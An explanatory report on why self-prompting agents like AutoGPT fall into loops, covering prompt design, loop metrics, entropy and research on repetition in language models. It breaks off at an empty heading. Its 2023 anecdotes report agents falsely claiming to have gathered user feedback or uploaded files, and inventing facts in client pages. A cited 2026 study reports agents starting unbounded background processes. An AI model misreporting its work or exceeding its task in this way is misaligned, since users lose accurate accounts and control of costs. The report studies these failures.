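# Loops in self-prompting AI agents such as AutoGPT: causes, cost and reliability

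## What is a self-prompting agent, and what does AutoGPT do at each step?

A self-prompting agent is a program that runs a language model in a cycle. A person states a goal once. The program then prompts the model for an action, carries the action out, adds the result to the model's input and prompts it again, until something ends the run. Each turn of the cycle is a step. AutoGPT, which the game developer Toran Bruce Richards released in March 2023, made the idea famous. Users soon complained that its agents kept repeating the same task, reported facts nobody had given them, or kept running and spending money long after they had stopped doing useful work.

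### Tokens, temperature and context

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are short pieces of text. *State of GPT* (Karpathy, 2023) puts a token at about three quarters of an English word and the number of different tokens at between 10,000 and 100,000. The model computes a score for each of them as a possible next token. Software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token, adds it to the text, and feeds the text back to the model for the next draw. A 300-word reply takes about 400 draws. No step checks whether a statement is true, so once a false statement is written, the model uses it to compute every later token just as it would a true one.

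The temperature setting controls how much chance enters the draw. If token $i$ has the score $z_i$, its probability at temperature $T$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens with scores of 2 and 1. It picks the first 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 62% at 2, 88% at 0.5, and practically always at 0.01. Yang, Yue and He (2023), in *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making*, tested AutoGPT at 0.01, and the results varied so little that they ran the plain agent only once. A low temperature makes a run easier to reproduce, but it also means that an unchanged context will produce nearly the same reply, even if that reply was bad.

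The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the program has to send all the text that should influence a reply with each call. This text is the context, and the context window is the most the model can take in. Allen Pike's *A 175-Billion-Parameter Goldfish* describes what happens to a chatbot with room for 3,000 words. As the conversation grows, the oldest text no longer fits, and in a naive design the chatbot's original instructions eventually drop out too.

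### One step, in order

The user first gives AutoGPT a name for the agent, a role and up to five goals, which AutoGPT saves in a settings file. In *Auto-GPT*, Dan Corin (2023) logged a run about managing an investment portfolio. The agent's first reply was that it needed information about the current state of the market and would start with a Google search.

The cycle then starts, and the program assembles a prompt. The prompt begins with a fixed block that Grootendorst, in *Decoding Auto-GPT*, divides into six parts: the agent's description and goals, constraints, commands, resources, instructions for evaluating itself, and an example of the required reply format. The forum user stevenic reproduced the whole block in *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt*. The block lists twenty commands, including "google", "browse_website", "write_to_file", "start_agent", "send_tweet" and "do_nothing". The constraints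 rule out help from the user and state that short-term memory holds only 4,000 words, so the model should save important information to files immediately. The block also includes a statement that every command has a cost and an instruction to finish in as few steps as possible.

The source file *AutoGPT/autogpt/chat.py* shows that, below the fixed block, the program adds the date and time, then retrieved memories labelled as events from the agent's past, then as many recent messages as fit, counting back from the newest. The prompt ends with a sentence telling the model to determine the next command. Richards's team kept this sentence separate from the fixed block because, according to a comment in the code, the material in between can distract the model from its immediate job of naming the next task.

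The model replies in a fixed format, with fields for a thought, the reasoning behind it, a plan, a criticism and a short summary for the user, followed by one command and its arguments. A program parses this reply, so the model can act only if it follows the format. Vicuna, one of the models Yang and colleagues tested, never produced the format correctly and completed no tasks.

The model writes its self-reflection in the criticism field, after the plan and before the command. Because the criticism is already in the text when the model generates the command, it can in principle change the command. It cannot take account of the command's result, which does not exist yet. In stevenic's example, where the goal was a short story about flowers, the first criticism warned against plagiarism and clichés, and the command that followed was a search for the meanings of flowers. The criticism applied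 to the story, which was still several steps away, and did not address whether the search was a good idea. Dan Chen's *Exploring Autonomous Agents* describes a stronger check, a second call in which the model judges whether the proposed action is good or bad. The main loop in a copy of the code from that spring makes only one call per step, so Chen may have read another version. In either design, the same kind of model does the planning and the criticism, using much the same text.

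By default, the program then stops and shows the user the command. The user can approve it, approve the next N commands at once, type feedback or quit. In "continuous mode", the program runs commands without waiting for approval.

After approval, the program executes the command. The result, called the observation, may be search results, the text of a web page, a notice that a file exists, or an error message. The program adds the observation to the message history. It also stores the reply, the observation and any human feedback together as one entry in a separate long-term memory, from which later steps can retrieve it. The forum user stevenic noticed that a past reply could therefore enter the next prompt twice, once from memory and once from the history, and take up double the space. The program then builds the next prompt and repeats the cycle.

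In the same copy of the code, if the program cannot parse a reply, it keeps the command from the previous step and either executes it again or offers it for approval again. A repeated action in an AutoGPT log can therefore come from this flaw in the program, even if the model did not repeat itself.

AutoGPT includes the goals in a fixed block that it sends with every call, so the agent doesn't lose them as Pike's naive chatbot could. The history does drop out of the prompt, oldest steps first, and with it the record of what the agent has already tried. Retrieval from long-term memory can bring a lost step back, but only if the search picks that entry. Within the window, the best record of progress is often the plan. In stevenic's transcript, the model copies its plan from reply to reply almost word for word and drops the first line when an item is done. If one reply fails to drop a finished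 line, the next prompt will contain a plan that lists the work as still to do.

The model decides when the goal is reached. One of its twenty commands is "task_complete", which takes a reason as its argument, and the program shuts down when a reply contains it. The loop has no separate check that compares the files on disk with the user's goals. Otherwise, the run ends when the user quits or, in continuous mode, when it reaches any step limit the user has set.

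### Three good steps and a bad one

In this invented example, the agent's task is to find three laptops under $1,000, compare them and save the comparison to a file. A run that is going well might start with the first three rows below.

| Step | Command | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for "best laptops under $1,000" | Titles and links of several reviews |
| 2 | Browse one review and ask for the price, weight and battery life of its top three | Figures for three models |
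| 3 | Write the comparison to laptops.txt | Notice that the file was written |
| 4 | Read user_preferences.txt | Error: no such file |

In each of the first three steps, the observation adds new information to the context, and the next command uses it. After the third step, the agent should reply "task_complete". Instead, its fourth reply includes the criticism that a good comparison should reflect the user's needs, which sounds sensible, and a command requesting a preferences file that nobody created. Sampling tokens can produce a plausible filename, but it does not ensure that the file exists. Chen reported a similar real case, in which an agent planning a child's birthday party tried to open daughter_preferences.txt, which did not exist.

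One bad step does little harm by itself. The error message goes into the context, and in the fifth reply the model may declare the task complete. It may also request the same file again, or create the file and fill it with made-up preferences, which a later step will read back as an observation in the same format as the figures from the review. Or it may start more searches to make the comparison more thorough, and the program has no check for whether the work was already good enough.

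### Spring 2023

Richards, who runs the company Significant Gravitas, uploaded AutoGPT to GitHub on 30 March 2023, according to Fortune (2023). He wanted an agent to email him the day's AI news, and found that existing models struggled with tasks that need long-term planning. The venture investor Yohei Nakajima released BabyAGI on 2 April. He modelled it on his own working day, in which he takes the first item on a list, adds new ones as they come up and reorders the list at night. He cut the published version to 105 lines of code, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Auto-GPT and BabyAGI*.

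Latent Space's *The Anatomy of Autonomy* stressed that both projects only put existing models to a new use. This helps explain how quickly the idea spread, since anyone with a paid OpenAI account could run a copy and change it. Within weeks AutoGPT had more GitHub stars than the Python language, according to Chen. Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT* described the project as an "experimental" application that would autonomously achieve whatever goal the user set.

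Reviewers who tried AutoGPT got weaker results. The fullest press account is a hands-on test that Tom's Hardware published on 22 April 2023. The reviewer, Avram Piltch, asked AutoGPT for a three-page website for a fictional web design company. He included stopping as a goal because he was not sure that it would otherwise stop. The run took about 45 minutes and dozens of steps, and produced three pages. However, the pages described a team of experienced developers that the company did not have. The privacy policy also included a statement that the company may collect names, addresses and browsing behaviour, although Piltch had specified that it collects no user data.

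Piltch also twice saw the agent plan an action and, one step later, write as if it had happened. In another session, for a Windows tutorial, the agent proposed testing its draft on a sample group of users. Piltch gave permission, and about ten seconds later the agent said it had refined the tutorial based on the feedback, although there had been no users and no feedback. During the website run, it wrote of uploading the pages to a server, although it had no login and, as far as Piltch knew, no command for uploading. In its next reply, it mentioned building on its successes with the file transfer.

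In the same test, BabyAGI could not get past the first item on its list. Piltch asked it for five Windows guides, but after writing one, it rewrote the whole list and started again at number one, sometimes with a topic it had covered two steps earlier. It didn't ask for approval between steps, and he thought it would have continued until his account ran out of credit. Each request cost him only a fraction of a cent, so the risk to his account came from the number of requests.

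These are one reviewer's runs, so they can't establish a failure rate, but other people described similar problems. The developer Sully Omar told Fast Company that his agent, assigned to do market research on waterproof shoes, had started researching shoelaces instead, and that such agents cannot recognise when they are looping. On OpenAI's forum, one user reported being more productive prompting GPT-4 by hand than watching AutoGPT struggle until it hit what he called a "death loop". Chen found the agents slow, expensive and prone to getting stuck when an action returned something unexpected, such as a web page that refused access.

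Many developers at the time blamed the loops on memory, saying that an agent repeats steps because it has no record of having done them. Karpathy similarly said that the model's "finite context window" could send an agent off track. Sequoia Capital's *Agents on the Brain* instead blamed a shortage of external feedback, which leaves nothing to correct an agent that has invented a step.

Neither the memory explanation nor the feedback explanation fully accounts for even the anecdotes of 2023. The memory explanation fits long runs, in which early attempts have left the context. It fits poorly when the agent repeats something from one or two steps back, because AutoGPT included its most recent messages in every prompt, so the earlier attempt would normally still have been there. It fits the imaginary focus group even less well, because nothing was missing from the agent's context, which instead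 contained a false sentence. The feedback explanation fits the focus group better, but it doesn't explain why Chen's agents also got stuck on error messages, which are external feedback.

### What became of the cycle

The original program still exists as AutoGPT Classic, but its developers no longer support it, and according to the documentation, nobody will update its dependencies or fix its issues. The name AutoGPT now refers to a platform on which users build agents from ready-made blocks or pick a finished one from a library. These agents run on a server, and the project's description says that outside events can trigger them and they can run continuously.

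AutoGPT's cycle has been much more successful than AutoGPT itself. The coding and research agents of 2026 still call a model, carry out the action it names, return the observation and call again, but they use far stronger models and tools that give clear results, such as test suites. Simon Willison quotes Karpathy on a paid version of OpenAI's Codex that works for an hour by itself and coherently restructures an entire code base. Managing the context window is now called "context engineering", which Karpathy describes as filling the window with the right information for the next step. Agents can still get stuck in loops. In *Cursor agent in auto mode stuck in indefinite loop* (2025), a user of the code editor Cursor reported that an agent gave the same output over and over, and asked that the program just terminate when this happens.

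## What counts as a loop, and what can entropy say about it?

"Loop entropy" has no settled definition in research on AI agents. In polymer physics it means the entropy lost when two parts of a chain molecule come together. Someone who applies the phrase to an agent may mean that the model has become very sure of its next word, or that the agent keeps choosing from the same few actions. Either can happen without the other. "Loop" by itself isn't much clearer, because AutoGPT users applied it to several different problems.

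### Four failures that people call loops

An action loop is the same action, or the same short cycle of actions, repeated without progress. The laptop agent would be in one if it kept requesting user_preferences.txt and getting an error that the file doesn't exist. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh et al., 2026) describes a real case. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It had one tool for finding an unvisited server and another for marking a server as visited. It ran the same search three times and got the coordinates 3,0 each time because it had not marked that server. The loop ended when it later did so. The model had done useful work between the first and second searches, so an action loop can occur in a run that is otherwise going well.

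Stagnant reasoning means that the agent writes nearly the same thought at successive steps, whether or not its actions repeat. The laptop agent might write before every step that a good comparison needs more reviews, then run a different search each time. Its actions would look varied, although its plan had not changed since the third step.

In a hallucination loop, a false statement by the agent enters its context, and the agent treats it as evidence in later steps. The agent doesn't have to repeat any action. AutoGPT's imaginary file upload in the Tom's Hardware test is a short example, because the agent's next reply built on it.

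A runaway run keeps consuming calls and money because no effective limit stops it. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes agents with access to email, the chat service Discord and a file system. In response to harmless requests, they readily started background processes with no stopping condition, which turned short tasks into unbounded ones. Such a process can be a runaway even if it does something new every minute. An agent that repeats one useless search under a limit of ten steps is in an action loop, but the limit prevents a runaway.

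A single run can contain several of these failures, but they need different remedies. A step limit ends a run that goes on too long, but it doesn't correct a false statement made at step two. A filter that blocks repeated calls won't stop an agent that keeps restating the same bad plan with a new search each time.

### Repetition that does useful work

Counting repeated commands would flag agents that are working normally. An agent that has started a job on a server might poll it, making the same status request every minute, and get the reply "running" nine times and then "done". An agent fixing a program might edit the code, run the tests, read the failure and edit again, using the same test command every time.

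*A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, by Duan, Shieh and colleagues, defines looping as repeating identical or equivalent actions "without making progress toward task completion". This is the right idea, but a program monitoring an agent usually cannot measure progress, so researchers have instead used proxies that they can read from a log.

The simplest substitute is to compare only the calls. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, counted a repetitive action whenever an agent called the same tool with exactly the same arguments for three or more turns in a row. Chen and colleagues also compare the results. They count a step as a loop if the agent made the same call at any earlier point in the run and both calls returned exactly the same observation. This excludes repeated calls that return new information, which made up 29.9% of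 Qwen3-8B's repeated calls before any extra training.

Even so, comparing results doesn't fully separate useful repetition from loops. If an agent polls a server and gets "running" twice, the rule counts the polling as a loop. It does the same for a second test run with the same failure message, although the agent has learned that its edit did not help. The rule can also miss real loops. An error message that includes the time of day is different on every call, so an agent could repeat a hopeless call indefinitely without a match. OpenHands, a platform for coding agents, flags an agent as stuck only after the same action has returned the same observation four times in a row. This allows short waits but detects real loops later.

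*TIDE* (2026) instead defines loops by the state of the environment. A cycle is a path that leaves a state and returns to it. The first pass through a cycle may have been exploration, so only identical passes immediately after it count as loops. The loop ratio is the share of all actions that belong to these repeated passes. An agent that does nothing but walk into the same wall ten times has a loop ratio of 90%. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) uses a looser rule that counts any sequence of three or more actions as a loop if it occurs at least twice in a trial, even if the agent does a lot of other work in between.

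Applied to three invented records of ten steps each, the rules disagree:

| Rule | Ten status checks, all "running" | Five different edits, each followed by the same test with the same failure | Two unchanged web pages opened in turn, five times each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seah and colleagues | Loop | No loop | No loop |
| Chen and colleagues | Loop | Loop | Loop |
| *TIDE* | Loop | No loop | Loop |
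| *Probing an Embodied LLM* | Loop | No loop | Loop |

All four rules flag the polling, though polling may be what the agent should do. The rule that requires identical consecutive calls misses the agent that alternates between two pages, even though that is the clearest loop of the three.

Loop rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare. *TIDE* reports loop ratios from zero to 63.3% across 17 models and five environments, with the highest from the small model Mistral-7B-Instruct on a grid puzzle. Among large models, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro never exceeded 0.2%, but gpt-oss-120b reached 9.5% in one environment. Chen and colleagues found at least one loop in 34.0% of runs by the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, even with its full history in the context. Their figure is a share of runs, while the loop ratio is a share of actions, so a single wasted call in a long run barely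 changes the loop ratio but is enough for them to count the run.

Runs that contain loops fail more often than runs that don't. When the program replaced older history with summaries, Qwen3-8B failed 85% of its looping runs and 68% of the others, while Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of its looping runs and 12% of the others. In *Probing an Embodied LLM*, where a model had to solve a mechanical puzzle with a limited number of actions, the share of trials with loops and the success rate had a correlation of −0.69. These figures don't show how much of the failure the loops caused. A task that is too hard for a model can cause both the loop and the failure, and an automated scan in the joint exercise labelled transcripts as repetitive much more often on hard tasks than on easy ones.

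### Two models in the joint testing exercise

The joint exercise is useful here because it measured repeated actions and stagnant reasoning separately in the same transcripts. AI safety institutes and government offices from nine members of an international network took part. For the cybersecurity part, they tested two openly released models, called Model E and Model F, on 79 tasks from the Intercode benchmark and 40 harder ones from Cybench. Each model had to find hidden strings of text by examining files and probing target systems. In the baseline runs, each model had ten tries per task, at a temperature of 0.7 and with a limit of 2.5 million tokens.

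Seah and colleagues counted reasoning as stagnant when two consecutive thoughts had a Jaccard similarity above 75%. Jaccard similarity is the number of items two sets share, divided by the number of different items in both together. For example, "I will search the file for the flag" and "I will search the folder for the flag" share six of their eight different words, which is exactly 75% and just short of counting as stagnant. The measure is crude, because changing "file" to "folder" could be the insight that solves the task, while a complete paraphrase of a failed plan would score low. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) found that a model's written reasoning can start to loop before its wording repeats, and word overlap would miss that early phase.

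Model E repeated an action in 28.9% of samples and had stagnant reasoning in 55.3%. For Model F the figures were 12.4% and 3.6%.

Seah and colleagues don't state how many samples these percentages refer to. Ten tries at each of 79 Intercode tasks make 790 samples per model, and Cybench adds 400, for a total of 1,190. The 3.6% can't come from 790 samples, because 28 of them would be 3.5% and 29 would be 3.7%. The percentages more likely cover both benchmarks, which would mean about 658 stagnant samples for Model E and 43 for Model F. Ten tries at one task are not independent, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of tries. But even if each of the 119 tasks counted as a single observation, the margin of error on each gap between the models would be about 10 percentage points, which is smaller than the gaps of 16.5 and 51.7 points. The two models did behave differently on these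 tasks, but they can't represent agents in general.

The difference has a lot to do with how often each model abandoned its runs. A sample counts as a loop if it contains even one repeated stretch, so a long run has more chances to count than a short one. Model F tended to end its runs early. It abandoned about 40% of its failed runs, while Model E abandoned less than 10%. On failed Cybench tasks, Model E reached the token limit about 81% of the time and Model F 19%.

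Yet Model E solved more tasks. In runs at a temperature of 1.0, it succeeded on 67.5% of Intercode attempts, compared with 56.5% for Model F, and on 10.5% of Cybench attempts, compared with 8.2%. Persistence may not be the reason, since the models differ in other ways and doubling the token limit to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. Still, a designer could lower an agent's loop rate without improving the agent, simply by making it quit sooner.

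Seah and colleagues attribute Model E's repeated actions to stagnant reasoning, in which it writes the same thought and so takes the same action. Their figures are consistent with this, but they also show that the two often occur separately. Stagnant thoughts appeared in 55.3% of Model E's samples and repeated actions in only 28.9%, so at least 26.4% had stagnant thoughts without repeated actions. In Model F, at least 8.8% of samples had repeated actions without stagnant thoughts. The thresholds explain part of the mismatch, since two similar thoughts count as stagnation while a repetitive action requires three identical calls. Still, a monitor that checked only actions would have missed many of Model E's stagnant samples.

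The published examples also show why someone should read a few transcripts before trusting the counts. In the example of a repetitive action, an agent typed "HEAD NORTH" three times. This looks like a command in a text adventure, where going north three times may take the player through three different rooms. In the example of stagnant reasoning, from turns 71 and 72 of a run, the agent wrote the same thought twice, saying it was giving up because the system did not respond to its tool calls. Each thought included a "give_up" command, so the agent had decided to stop, but the run continued. The command appears inside the text of the thought, so the program may never have executed it.

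The analysts also measured hallucinations, defined as factually incorrect, misleading or unjustified information. They found them in about 75.7% of Model F's runs and 66.4% of Model E's. Hallucinations appeared in 94.7% of failures but also in 47.8% of successes, so an agent can often hallucinate and still complete the task. In another part of the exercise, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, human annotators judged at least 89% of outputs free of hallucination. That part used other models and tasks, and the gap shows how much such a rate depends on what people are looking for. Neither part measured the rate of hallucination loops, which would require checking whether later steps relied on the hallucinated information.

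### Entropy and its three uses

Entropy measures how unpredictable the next item in a series is. If item $i$ has the probability $p_i$, the entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. The entropy of $n$ items is highest when they are all equally likely, at $\log_2 n$ bits. The formula works for any set of probabilities, and researchers who study agents apply it to at least three different sets.

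The first is the model's uncertainty about its next token. In the earlier example of two tokens with scores of 2 and 1, the entropy is 0.84 bits at a temperature of 1. It rises to 0.96 bits at a temperature of 2, falls to 0.53 at 0.5, and is practically zero at 0.01. Because the scores never change, an entropy figure means little without the temperature. *Circular Reasoning* reports that this entropy drops toward zero when a model's text begins to loop. Duan, Shieh and colleagues compute an action entropy from the token probabilities of an agent's actions and propose it as an early warning.

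Action entropy can also mean the spread of an agent's recent actions, which an observer can calculate from a log of those actions alone. The observer takes the last ten actions, for example, counts how often each one occurs and puts the shares into the entropy formula. The result describes what the agent did and doesn't use the model's own probabilities. A model could be unsure at every step and still happen to pick the same action, or be sure of a different action each time.

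The third use of entropy is to measure the variety of characters in a text, based on the share of each letter, space and punctuation mark. This is a poor test for repetition. If a model writes the same paragraph ten times, the count of every character is multiplied by ten, so the shares and the entropy stay the same.

### Ten actions

The table shows the spread of recent actions for five invented records. Each letter stands for one action with its arguments, and T is a test command.

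| Actions in order | What happens | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| A B C D E F G H I J | Ten different actions | 3.32 bits |
| A B A B A B A B A B | Two actions alternate | 1 bit |
| A A A A A A A A A A | One action repeats | 0 bits |
| A B C D E A B C D E | A cycle of five actions repeats | 2.32 bits |
| A T B T C T D T E T | Five edits, each followed by the same test | 2.16 bits |

In the first three rows, entropy separates the loops from the varied run. Ten different actions each have a share of one tenth, so the entropy is $\log_2 10$, or 3.32 bits. Two alternating actions have a share of one half each, which gives 1 bit, and a single repeated action gives 0. An alarm set to go off below 1.5 bits would catch both loops but not the varied run.

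In the cycle of five, each action has a share of one fifth, so the entropy is 2.32 bits however many times the agent repeats the cycle. Yet anyone who has seen two rounds can predict every later action. The agent that is editing and testing has a lower entropy, 2.16 bits, so any threshold that flags the cycle of five also flags this useful work.

Entropy also depends on how the observer labels actions. If the observer records only the tool's name and not its arguments, the five edits count as one action, and the entropy of the last row falls from 2.16 bits to 1 bit, the same as the alternating loop.

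The formula misses the cycle because it uses only the shares and ignores the order. An agent that picks at random among five actions has the same 2.32 bits in the long run as one that repeats them in a fixed cycle. Conditional entropy takes order into account by measuring how uncertain the next action $b$ is once the previous action $a$ is known:

$$H(b \mid a) = -\sum_a p(a) \sum_b p(b \mid a) \log_2 p(b \mid a)$$

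In the fixed cycle, B always follows A and C always follows B, so the conditional entropy is 0. For the agent that picks at random, it is still 2.32 bits.

Ten steps are far too few to estimate the entropy of the next action given the current one. In the record of ten different actions, each action occurs once and so has at most one successor. The estimate is therefore 0, the same as for the loop. Even with only five possible actions, there are 25 possible pairs, and a record of ten steps contains nine. The observer needs to see each action many times to know whether its successor is always the same.

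Looking back one step may also not be enough. If an agent repeats the cycle search, search, open, a search is followed by another search half the time and by "open" the other half, so the conditional entropy is 0.67 bits even though the loop is perfectly regular. Looking back two steps reduces it to 0, but with five possible actions there are 125 three-action combinations to estimate. For short, exact cycles, comparing the last few actions with the ones before them is simpler.

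### Confidence can be justified

Entropy measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are, whether on a right answer or a wrong one, so low entropy does not mean that something has gone wrong. When the laptop agent has written its comparison to the file, for example, the best next command is "task_complete", and a good model should give it a probability close to 1. Entropy should also be low when the model is copying a filename or closing a bracket.

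In *TIDE*, the average action entropy was markedly lower on loop steps than on other steps. *TIDE* interprets this as evidence that most loops stem from over-confidence, with the agent fixed on an erroneous path. The model was confident during the loops, but the comparison can't establish that confidence started them. Several identical actions in the context can make another one more likely, so the low entropy could be a result of the loop. The averages also don't show how to interpret a single low reading, which could just as well come from a step where the model was confident and correct.

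High entropy doesn't prove that an agent is making progress either. When the joint exercise raised Model E's temperature from 0.55 to 1.15 on the Intercode tasks, the number of distinct tool messages, a rough measure of how many different things the agent tried, rose by about 142%, but the agent's average score fell by about 39%.

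## Why does a language model keep repeating text it has begun to repeat?

A language model's output becomes part of its context. Once a sentence has appeared there twice, a third copy usually becomes more likely, and a fourth more likely still. Researchers noticed this in single replies years before AutoGPT, so most of the evidence is about text, and only part of it applies to an agent's actions.

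### The most probable text is often repetitive

A good model's most probable text may not be its best. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) showed this in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* with GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model with 762 million parameters. They gave it the opening of a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes and generated the rest by beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations and favours those with the highest total probability. The continuation named the National Autonomous University of Mexico and then repeated the name over and over.

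When Holtzman and colleagues instead drew each token from the model's full set of probabilities, the loop disappeared, but the text stopped making sense, and the unicorns became cattle called Bolivian Cavalleros. They blamed the tens of thousands of tokens that are each very improbable. Together these have enough probability that the software regularly draws one, which then becomes part of the context. Their remedy, nucleus sampling (also called top-p), draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold such as 0.9.

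They also noticed that a phrase became more probable each time it recurred. This held for nearly every phrase they tried, even random ones.

In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured how repeating a sentence changes the probability of its tokens. For example, they compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love oranges. I love" with its probability after "I love" alone. They tested 3,000 sentences, a third each from Wikipedia, books and random words, and repeated each one up to 100 times. Their model had 750 million parameters and was trained on Wikipedia articles. After a single copy, more than 90% of the tokens were more probable than they had been the first time. The probabilities kept rising with further copies and then levelled off.

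Xu and colleagues suggest that the model has learned a shortcut, finding an earlier place with the same wording and copying what came next. This is often useful, for example when a person's name recurs. The model can't have learned to repeat sentences by imitating ordinary prose, because only about 0.02% of the sentences in its training collection repeat the one before. Xu and colleagues also found that repetition raised a sentence's probability faster and further if the sentence was probable from the start. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, produces such sentences and then copies them. Random sampling helps because it produces less probable sentences and sometimes picks a different token even when the copy is most probable.

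Further training can also reduce this repetition. Xu and colleagues trained the model on artificial text made of one sentence repeated throughout, using a penalty that taught it to give the sentence a lower probability with each copy. The model then repeated itself less and predicted ordinary text as well as before.

Researchers disagree about what causes this repetition. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, found a strong correlation between repetition in a model's training data and in its output. When they stopped the model from attending to repeated words during training, loops became much rarer. Other researchers attribute the loops to induction heads, parts of the network that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. The two explanations are compatible, since repeated training data affects how induction heads develop.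 According to *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026), the dispute has lasted because the causal experiments cover only a few models trained for those experiments, and nobody has compared many independently trained models on the same measure.

### How long a loop lasts

Suppose that after each copy of a cycle, another copy follows with probability $r$. The first copy is certain, a second occurs with probability $r$, a third with probability $r^2$, and so on. The average number of copies is therefore

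$$1 + r + r^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

Raising $r$ from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the average number of times the cycle runs from 10 to 100.

For a sentence, $r$ is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. A sentence of 20 tokens needs an average probability of about 99.5% per token to reach an $r$ of 0.9, and 99.95% to reach 0.99. To stay in a long loop, a model therefore has to give every repeated token a very high probability, because a lower probability at even one token can let it leave the loop.

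$r$ usually rises as the loop goes on, because of the effect that Xu and colleagues measured. Suppose it is 0.5 after the first copy, 0.8 after the second, 0.95 after the third and 0.99 from then on. The loop then ends within three copies 62% of the time, and otherwise runs for 103 copies on average. A few early draws can therefore make two replies to the same prompt very different.

*When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) repeated this kind of measurement on eleven newer open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, using up to 200 copies. The probabilities climbed steeply over the first few copies, and most then kept rising slowly. After 200 copies, the typical chance of a token other than the repeated one was about 1 in 400 in Llama-3.2-3B, the highest of the eleven, and about 1 in 65 million in Gemma-2-9B, the lowest. Because Chen and Wang supplied the copies, these figures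 show how hard it is for a model to leave a loop, but not how often it enters one.

### Reasoning models on competition mathematics

Models that follow instructions well loop less than GPT-2 did, but loops came back with reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested nine open reasoning models on the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students. They drew 20 responses to each problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. They counted a response as looping if it repeated the same string of 30 consecutive words or word pieces so that the string appeared at least 20 times.

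The rule is strict because a looser one also counts harmless repetition. When the researchers tried a 10-gram that appears at least 10 times, the rate for one model, QwQ-32B, rose from 4% to 49%. They read the extra cases and found that nearly all were harmless, such as a calculation that reused a long expression.

All nine models looped at low temperatures. With greedy decoding (temperature 0), the smallest model in the DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen family looped in 76% of its responses and the largest in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B was distilled from the much larger QwQ-32B, meaning that it learned from reasoning QwQ-32B had written. This student model looped in 30% of its responses and its teacher in 4%. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop no more than the teacher. Pipis and colleagues therefore trace the loops to errors in learning, meaning differences between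 the probabilities in the training text and those the model learned.

Hard problems produced more loops. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to the 20 hardest problems and 13% of its responses to the 20 easiest, ranked by accuracy at a temperature of 0.8. With greedy decoding, the 20 responses to one problem are nearly identical, so each rate rests on about 20 independent cases rather than 400. The gap is large enough to be meaningful even with so few cases, but the exact figures could easily shift with other problems.

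The two Phi-4 reasoning models were the exception and looped more on easy problems. They often found the answer, output it and then endlessly repeated a sentence about producing it in plain text. A theory that attributes loops to hard steps doesn't explain this failure to stop after finding the answer.

### When the right step is hard to learn

Pipis and colleagues examined a response in which OpenThinker3-1.5B had to pair up twelve letters and work out a probability. It began well, then wrote again and again that each word consists of two letters in alphabetical order. Restating this is always correct and easy, whereas the next useful step required an insight. Pipis and colleagues cut the response just before the final loop and had both this student model and its teacher continue from there. All five of the student's greedy continuations looped, and none of the teacher's five did. When they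 drew 50 continuations from each model at a temperature of 0.7, GPT-5 judged that 34 of the teacher's and one of the student's contained a useful insight.

Their Proposition 3.1 describes how training could produce this preference. An "action" here is a short piece of reasoning, not a tool call. Suppose there are $n$ kinds of situation, all equally common in the training text, and each has its own correct next step. In every situation, the text takes the correct step with probability $1-p$ and an easy step, such as restating a fact, with probability $p$. Now suppose the model can't tell the situations apart. It then sees the easy step in a share $p$ of all examples and each of the $n$ correct steps in a share $(1-p)/n$. Standard training rewards a model for matching these shares, so it learns

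$$P(\text{easy step}) = p, \qquad P(\text{each hard step}) = \frac{1-p}{n}$$

With $p = 0.3$ and $n = 5$, the easy step has a probability of 0.30, and the remaining 0.70 is split equally among five correct steps, at 0.14 each. Greedy decoding therefore picks the easy step, even though the correct step appears more than twice as often in the training text. If the easy step brings the model back to the same situation, the model takes it again. With $p = 0.3$, greedy decoding picks the easy step whenever the model confuses three or more situations.

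To show the effect of temperature, the table applies the temperature formula to the same six probabilities. It assumes that they don't change from one pass to the next.

| Temperature | Easy step | Correct step | Average passes before the model leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23% | 15% | 1.3 |
| 1 | 30% | 14% | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 48% | 10% | 1.9 |
| 0.2 | 90% | 2% | 10 |
| 0.1 | 99.8% | 0.05% | 409 |
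| 0 | 100% | 0% | Never leaves |

A higher temperature soon gets the model out of the loop, but the model then usually takes one of the four wrong steps. The correct step never has more than a one-in-six chance at any temperature, because more randomness gives the model no information about which step is correct.

Pipis and colleagues tested the idea on small models that they trained to find a path through a graph. The model has to go from a start point to a junction, choose one of five paths and follow it to a goal. In the training data, each move leads toward the goal with probability 0.7 and back to the start with probability 0.3. Only the choice at the junction is hard. With greedy decoding, the trained model kept moving back and forth between the start and the junction and reached the goal 5.5% of the time. Picking a path at random would succeed 20% of the time. When the paths were shorter,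 the choice was easier to learn and looping almost disappeared.

When the training walks also included some wrong turns, the model could recover from its own mistakes. At a temperature of 1, it reached the goal in 72% of attempts, but its walks averaged 67 steps, compared with 25 for a perfect learner. Similarly, OpenThinker's students rarely loop on the AIME problems at higher temperatures, but their responses are still longer than the teacher's.

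### The same mistake on every return

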